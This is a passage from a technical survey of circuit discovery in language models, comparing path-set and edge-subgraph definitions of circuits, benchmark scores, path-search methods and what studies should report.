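where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A score of 0 means that the circuit restores none of the difference, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

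To compare search methods without choosing one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues consider a series of circuits $C_k$, each containing at most a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. They define two metrics:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly circuits perform the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and estimate the areas from those points.

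Brunello and colleagues report the following scores for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters). The multiple-choice questions ask about the colours of objects.

| Method | GPT-2, names: CPR | GPT-2, names: CMD | Qwen, names: CPR | Qwen, names: CMD | Qwen, multiple choice: CPR | Qwen, multiple choice: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
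| Edge activation patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| IPE, removing paths | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual input | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Edge activation patching patches one edge at a time and measures the effect on the output. On GPT-2, the counterfactual version of IPE did about as well as edge activation patching. The highest CPR for this task in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* was 2.43, from a method that averages the edge scores of four other methods. No method in that comparison had a CMD below 0.02.

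A CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02 cannot describe the same series of circuits. The average distance from 1 is at least the distance of the average from 1, so a CPR of 2.24 implies a CMD of at least 1.24. But one list of edge scores can produce two series. Adding the edges with the highest positive scores first gives circuits that outperform the model, while ranking edges by absolute value also includes edges that oppose the answer. So the two numbers show that the IPE scores are useful for both purposes, but not that one circuit achieves both results.

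*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD because a method that correctly identifies components with large negative effects gets a worse CMD score. The method includes these components early, which makes its small circuits less faithful.

On Qwen-2.5, both versions of IPE scored only slightly better than random. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges. Qwen-2.5 has many more layers than GPT-2 small, and the search kept finding new paths made of edges it had already scored. A lower threshold might help, but the computation required would grow exponentially. They consider the current method unsuitable for much larger models.

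### What the benchmark could not measure

The benchmark accepts lists of nodes and edges, or a score for each, but not lists of paths. Brunello and colleagues therefore scored each edge by adding up the scores of all complete paths that contain it. The benchmark then tested edge subgraphs built from these totals.

The conversion discards the information that distinguishes a path set from an edge subgraph. Suppose a search on the three-block network returns $p_4$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$) and $p_7$ ($x \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$), each with a score of 1. The two paths share no edges, so six edges get a score of 1 and the other four get 0. Another search might return $p_3$ ($x \to f_1 \to y$) and $p_8$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$), also with scores of 1. These paths use the same six edges once each, so the edge totals are identical. Both searches would get the same benchmark result even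 though they have no path in common.

In a linear model, the effect of patching an edge is the sum of the effects of all the paths through it. If the search found every path in such a model, its totals would equal the scores from edge activation patching. This may be why the two methods scored so similarly on GPT-2. The MIB results show how well path scores can rank edges, but not whether the paths themselves are a better description of the model. Testing that would require running the path set directly, as in the induction experiment of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

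### Choosing paths from pruned graphs

In *Skill Path*, Chen and colleagues look for paths that GPT-2 small uses for a general skill rather than for one prompt. They study using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (following a pattern set by examples in the prompt). They split each layer into simpler terms plus compensation terms, then search in three steps.

First, Chen and colleagues write two altered versions of each text. The *background text* omits what is needed for the skill but keeps much of the rest. The *self text* contains only the end of the original. In one induction example from the earlier version of their paper, the original is "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese", which GPT-2 small continues with "lesson". The background text is "chinese lesson 1.2: The" and the self text is "chinese".

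Next, they prune the model separately for the original and each altered version. By default they use the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues and produce one pruned graph for every ten samples. Finally, they score each path $p$ by

$$\mathrm{Eff}(p) = \frac{\text{number of samples with } p \text{ in the original graph but in neither altered graph}}{\text{number of samples}},$$

and keep the paths whose scores exceed a threshold.

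The search counts a path as present when pruning has kept all its edges, and never patches paths individually. The original graph therefore includes every splice of its paths. The comparison between texts can still produce a set of paths that no edge subgraph can express. Suppose the original graph contains the six edges of $p_4$ and $p_7$, and therefore also $p_3$ and $p_8$. If an altered graph contains $p_3$ but none of the others, the search drops $p_3$ and keeps the other three. Splicing $p_7$ and $p_4$ at $f_1$ gives $p_3$, so the remaining set is not closed under splicing.

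Any mistakes made during pruning carry over to the paths. Chen and colleagues argue that testing individual edges can miss redundant causes, as when two people throw stones at a bottle and either stone would have broken it. They say that considering whole paths avoids this problem. But greedy pruning may already have removed one of two redundant edges, and the later steps cannot restore a path that used it.

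### What happens when skill paths are removed

To test the paths, Chen and colleagues removed them from the pruned graphs and checked how often the model still gave its original output. They used 500 samples from each of six datasets, one for the previous-token skill, one for induction and four for in-context learning.

| Removed from the pruned graph | Samples with the original output |
|---|---|
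| Nothing | 100% |
| 50 random paths | 46–62% |
| 500 random paths | 18–30% |
| All the paths found for one dataset (325–622 paths) | 0–8% |

The skill paths matter more than random ones. However, the last row covers every combination of dataset and path set, including those that pair one skill's paths with another skill's dataset. For example, when the in-context-learning paths were removed, the model kept at most 1% of its original outputs on the previous-token samples. The main test therefore does not show that a set of paths is specific to its skill.

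Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the sets of paths, because they expect complex skills to build on simpler ones. They then removed only the paths that were not also in the set for the samples being tested, and at least 81% of the outputs stayed the same. For example, removing 129 induction paths that were not previous-token paths preserved 88% of the outputs on previous-token samples, compared with 42% after removing 100 random edges. This is better evidence that the shared paths cause most of the damage.

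The overlap also looks specific to related skills. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74% also appear in the previous-token paths. The overlap was 19% when Chen and colleagues compared the pruned graphs directly. For the greater-than task, which should not need induction, only 13% of the edges appear in the induction paths.

Three features of the tests limit what we can conclude from them:

- **The starting point.** Pruning had already removed most of what the output did not need, including possible backups. Removing the same paths from the full model might do less damage.
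- **Paths or edges.** The paper describes the tests as removing paths, but the appendix of the earlier version describes them as removing edges from a total of 6,875. Removing an edge also removes every other path through it.
- **The choice of samples.** According to the earlier version, the highest path score was at first only 0.54 for the previous-token skill and 0.61 for induction. The thresholds were 0.6 and 0.7, so no path would have passed. Chen and colleagues repeatedly split the samples into two groups and kept the group with higher scores. The resulting paths may therefore describe only some of the texts that seem to call for the skill.

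Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the skill paths alone cannot restore the model's output, because they leave out the background and self effects. In the earlier version, they report that only a threshold of 0 fully preserves the output, and that recovery is almost impossible above 0.7. The paths are therefore not a sufficient circuit in the sense of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They instead show which routes appear when a skill is needed and disappear when it is not.

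### Searching for heads first

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left the search over combinations of paths to future work, but they tried a simple search over attention heads, which has far fewer options. They used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-". For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they sent the counterfactual input along all paths through that head and measured how much the predictions changed. They then added heads to the hypothesis in order of this change, largest first.

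Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the loss, and eight heads recovered 98.0%. All the MLPs remained part of the hypothesis, so this does not mean that eight heads perform the task alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described the method as far from optimal but useful as a starting point. Ranking heads one at a time can also miss redundant heads.

Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) speeds up a different search over heads. This search excludes MLPs and treats a "path" as a pair of heads, a sender and a receiver. It starts with the output as the receiver and finds the heads that affect it most. Those heads become the next receivers, and the search continues backward. It returns a list of heads rather than complete paths.

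Before this search, Andersen and colleagues use two fast scores to discard heads that seem irrelevant. One score depends on a head's weights and activations, and the other on its weights and how much its activations differ between the reference and counterfactual inputs. They keep heads selected by either score, because a head can matter for a task even if it behaves similarly on both inputs.

Across four models and five tasks, this first step removed 56% of the heads on average. The whole procedure needed 2.45 to 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations than path patching on the full model. The resulting circuits were slightly smaller but restored less of the original difference in logits, on average 70.42% against 76.00%. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the score fell from 96.95% with 21 heads to 82.47% with 19. The later search cannot recover a head that the first step has discarded.

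The same first step could make a search for complete paths cheaper. If we removed 56% of the heads in GPT-2 small evenly across its layers, an average of 5.28 heads per layer would remain. With one input per head, the number of paths would fall from $26^{12}$ to about

$$(6.28 \times 2)^{12} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{13},$$

a reduction by a factor of about 6,000. An uneven distribution of the remaining heads would reduce the number further. Even so, a search at a billion paths per second would take more than four hours for each pair of inputs, so it would still need a threshold or a limit on the number of paths it keeps.

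## Choosing a definition and translating between them

Automatic searches mostly return edges, but many claims about how a model works concern paths. A researcher who has one and needs the other can turn the paths into edges, list the paths that the edges contain, or redraw the graph so that a set of edges represents the claim exactly.

### From paths to edges

To convert a list of paths into an edge subgraph:

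1. Keep every edge that appears in at least one listed path.
2. Count the complete paths in the subgraph with one pass over its edges. If the count equals the length of the list, the two circuits are the same and the conversion is finished.
3. Otherwise, list the extra paths, which all come from splicing.
4. Run both circuits on the same pairs of inputs and report the unexplained effect of each.

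In the three-block network with $f_0(x) = 2x$, $f_1(z) = z^2$ and $f_2(z) = z$, the full model outputs 24 on the reference input $x_r = 1$ and 0 on the counterfactual input $x_c = 0$. The paths $p_4$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$) and $p_7$ ($x \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$) together use six edges, and the subgraph of those edges also contains $p_3$ and $p_8$.

| Circuit | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
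|---|---|---|---|
| $p_4$ and $p_7$ | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| The same with $p_3$ | 10 | 14 | 42% |
| The same with $p_3$ and $p_8$ (all six edges) | 18 | 6 | 75% |

The edge subgraph scores much better, but 13 of its 18 units of output appear only when we add two paths that nobody proposed. Reporting only the 75% score would make the original claim look much better supported than it is.

Converting between a path set and an edge subgraph can change the circuit's output without changing its score. For example, if the model outputs 24, a path set that outputs 20 and an edge subgraph that outputs 28 are both off by 4. The average difference between the two circuits' outputs is therefore worth reporting along with their scores.

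Step 3 is practical only if there are few extra paths. Suppose two paths in GPT-2 small each go through one head and the MLP in every layer, and their heads differ in every layer. With one input per head, the two paths use 49 edges in total. Those edges contain $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ paths, because a path can take either head in each of the 12 layers.

### From edges to paths

Translating a subgraph of edges into a set of paths loses nothing if the dropped edges carry values from a single counterfactual run. But the list of paths may be too long to write down, so we count the paths before listing them.

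Add the edge $f_0 \to y$ to the six edges above. One pass gives:

| Node | Kept edges from | Routes from the input |
|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | $x$ | 1 |
| $f_1$ | $x$, $f_0$ | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| $f_2$ | $f_1$ | 2 |
| $y$ | $f_0$, $f_1$, $f_2$ | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |

There are only five paths, so we can list them. Following the kept edges backward from $y$ gives $p_2$, $p_3$, $p_4$, $p_7$ and $p_8$. Path patching can then shorten this list in ways that edge pruning cannot. For example, with the functions above, the five paths give an output of 20 and dropping $p_3$ lowers it to 15, but no set of edges contains exactly the four remaining paths.

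For GPT-2 small, we can estimate how soon listing becomes impractical. If we keep each edge at random with probability $d$, a path through $k$ components survives with probability $d^{k+1}$. Combining this with the earlier count of paths by length gives an expected total of

$$d\,(1+36d)^{12}(1+d)^{12}.$$

| Share of edges kept | Number of edges | Expected complete paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 325 | 0.5 |
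| 2% | 650 | 17 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 21,000 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 28 million |

Real circuits probably contain more paths than random ones of the same size, because searches favour edges that connect. When there are too many paths to list, the total is still worth reporting, as is the number of paths through each component, which is the number of routes into it times the number of routes out. In the small example, $f_1$ lies on $2 \times 2 = 4$ of the five paths.

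### Refining the graph

A third option is to change the graph so that we can express the claim as a set of edges. For example, we can copy a component, as we did with $f_1$, and divide its outgoing edges between the copies. With a second copy of $f_1$, the three-block network has 12 edges instead of 10, and all 256 path sets are edge subgraphs, up from 160.

For a particular path set, a component needs one copy for each different set of important routes into it, not counting the empty set. The cost in GPT-2 small depends on how many components we copy:

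| Graph | Edges |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 32,491 |
| With a second copy of the MLP in layer 5 | 32,569 |
| With a copy of every component for each edge that leaves it | 4.1 million |
| Treeified graph | more than $10^{22}$ |

The graph with 4.1 million edges can express any claim about which triples of consecutive components matter. But a researcher interested in only one MLP can copy just that MLP and add 78 edges.

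We can also split a component into parts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing a layer into heads, a sequence into token positions, or an activation into its projection onto a chosen subspace and the remainder. Suppose one later head uses half of an MLP's neurons and another uses the other half. If we treat the halves as separate nodes, we can express this with edges and run each neuron only once, so the test creates fewer unnatural mixtures than copying does. We need copies if both heads use the same neurons.

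Using smaller components as nodes can also require more computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models that each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

A larger graph does not always produce a larger circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split each edge that enters a head's query or key into one edge per direction. They get these directions by factoring the matrix that compares queries with keys into pairs of directions. GPT-2 small has 20,880 edges into queries and keys and up to 64 directions per head, so there are up to about 1.3 million candidate edges. Yet the circuits they find for single name-completion prompts contain 154 edges on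 average, compared with 639 for an earlier method that chose components and directions separately. These circuits explain why heads attend where they do, but do not trace what led an MLP to produce its output.

### When each definition is the better choice

Edges are the better choice for pruning large models automatically. Wu and Barez count 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B, about 12 times as many as in GPT-2 small. With 16 layers of 32 heads, the same model has $(97 \times 2)^{16} \approx 4 \times 10^{36}$ paths, about $10^{14}$ times as many as GPT-2 small. Gradient methods can score all the edges in a fixed number of runs, regardless of how many edges the model has. Edges are also the practical choice for comparing search methods, because the main benchmark doesn't accept lists of paths.

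Path sets are better when a component passes different information to different downstream inputs. The induction hypothesis of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is an example. At the position of [B], a layer 0 head may pass information about the previous token to an induction head's key, and information about [B] itself to the value. If each head at each position is a single node, no edge subgraph can express this hypothesis, because any subgraph containing both paths also contains a path from the previous token to the value, which the hypothesis excludes. The model has only two layers, so testing the paths directly was practical.

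Paths are also the right choice for testing a specific chain of components, which is possible in larger models if the graph is coarse. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested chains of whole layers in two models with about 8 billion parameters. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they wanted to know which layers must process the name before the model can answer "German".

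The test of layers 4 and 8 feeds the name's embedding straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. The layers in between receive values from a run with "Bill Gates" in place of "Angela Merkel". If the chain is complete, the model still answers "German" when all later layers reuse the output of layer 8 at the name's position.

A model with 32 layers has $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, such chains. Instead of testing them all, Hochman and colleagues jump as far ahead as possible at each step while the answer stays correct, which requires testing at most $32 + 31 + \dots + 1 = 528$ jumps. For most facts, they found at least one alternative chain that also works. A chain can contain more than one path in the sense used here, because each layer also passes on its own input. A chain of two layers, for example, contains four paths. The result shows which layers are enough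 to process the name, but not which heads or MLPs inside them matter.

In intermediate cases, it makes sense to search for edges first and then list the paths they form. A circuit with a few hundred edges in GPT-2 small may contain few enough paths to test one by one. The paths still need testing because the edge search didn't test them individually.

### Circuits built from many inputs

Most searches average edge scores over a dataset and return one circuit, which assumes that the model processes every input the same way. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

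| Inputs used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit describes a single mechanism.

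Merging can also create paths that neither mechanism used, which follows from the splicing test. In the hourglass, if addition prompts use $a_1 \to s \to b_1$ and box prompts use $a_2 \to s \to b_2$, the merged subgraph also contains $a_1 \to s \to b_2$ and $a_2 \to s \to b_1$. More generally, suppose one mechanism has $i_1$ routes into $s$ and $o_1$ routes out, and the other has $i_2$ and $o_2$, with no routes shared. The merged subgraph then has $(i_1 + i_2)(o_1 + o_2)$ paths through $s$, of which $i_1 o_2 + i_2 o_1$ are new. For example, if one mechanism has 3 routes in and 2 out, and the other has 2 in and 4 out, 16 of the 30 paths belong to neither mechanism.

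The number of new paths can be much larger when circuits share many components. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name higher on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges. If the edges were placed at random, the formula above would give about 1,100 paths in one circuit, 2,700 in the other and 800,000 in their union. More than 99% of the paths in the merged circuit would belong to neither original. The paper's finding also means that a reported circuit may be only one of many that can do the task.

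Splicing adds paths only if the mechanisms differ both in how they enter a shared component and in how they leave it. Two published examples differ on just one side:

- **Different routes in.** Franco and colleagues found that the circuits for individual name-completion prompts in GPT-2 small form two groups, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second. Head 9.9 copies the name in both groups. When the name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, but when it comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues.
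- **Different routes out.** Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, studied a two-layer model that adds three-digit numbers. When it predicts the third digit of the answer, layer 0 works the same way for three-digit and four-digit answers, but layer 1 does not. The third digit is the ones digit in one case and the tens digit in the other.

Merging the circuits in either example might not create new paths at the shared components, but it would hide which route the model uses on which input. A merged list of paths would also hide this, although it never adds new paths. Keeping the circuits separate, and describing the inputs each one applies to, avoids both problems.

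Such differences seem common within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. They suggest grouping the inputs before searching for a circuit, and tried to do this automatically by clustering inputs by their edge scores. This separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but was not consistently better than random grouping for the other pairs.

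How much circuits appear to vary between inputs depends on which components are the nodes of the graph. Li and Subramani found circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and measured what share of each circuit's nodes appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. With one of their two scoring methods, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLPs but 3.9% for neurons. However, the circuits of heads and MLPs were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. These measurements compare nodes, so they do not show whether the examples use the same paths.

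Searching on one input at a time avoids merging but gives noisier scores. In GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez found that 1,000-edge circuits for single name-completion prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance, while one circuit of the same size built from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Grouping similar inputs is a compromise between the two.

### What to report

Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two tested their circuits in the same way. The test used affects the result. The published circuit for the name-completion task recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name in its original test, which replaced whole components. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median recovery was well over 100%.

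To let others rerun a test, a report should state:

- **The graph.** This includes what counts as a node, whether token positions are separate, and how many inputs each head has. For example, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) splits each head into key, query, value and output nodes. In GPT-2 small, connecting the first three to the output node adds 432 edges, so the same circuit has a different edge count.
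- **The definition.** A report should say whether the circuit is a list of components, edges or paths, and test it in the same form. For edges, it should give the number of complete paths. For paths, it should say whether splicing adds any.
- **The replacement values.** These may come from another input, an average or zero. For averages, the number of examples matters, because Miller and colleagues found that the name-completion circuit scored higher when they averaged over more of them.
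- **The MLPs between heads.** A "direct" effect may or may not include routes through them, depending on whether they recompute.
- **The inputs and the score.** A report should describe the dataset and any groups within it, and show how much the score varies between inputs. It should also say which input the test starts from, and whether it changes the circuit or everything else.

The replacement values can determine which edges belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a program instead of training. At each position, it computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One edge gives a head information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit can omit this edge if its value is replaced with the value from another input, since nothing changes, but must include it if the value is set to zero, since that destroys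 the information.
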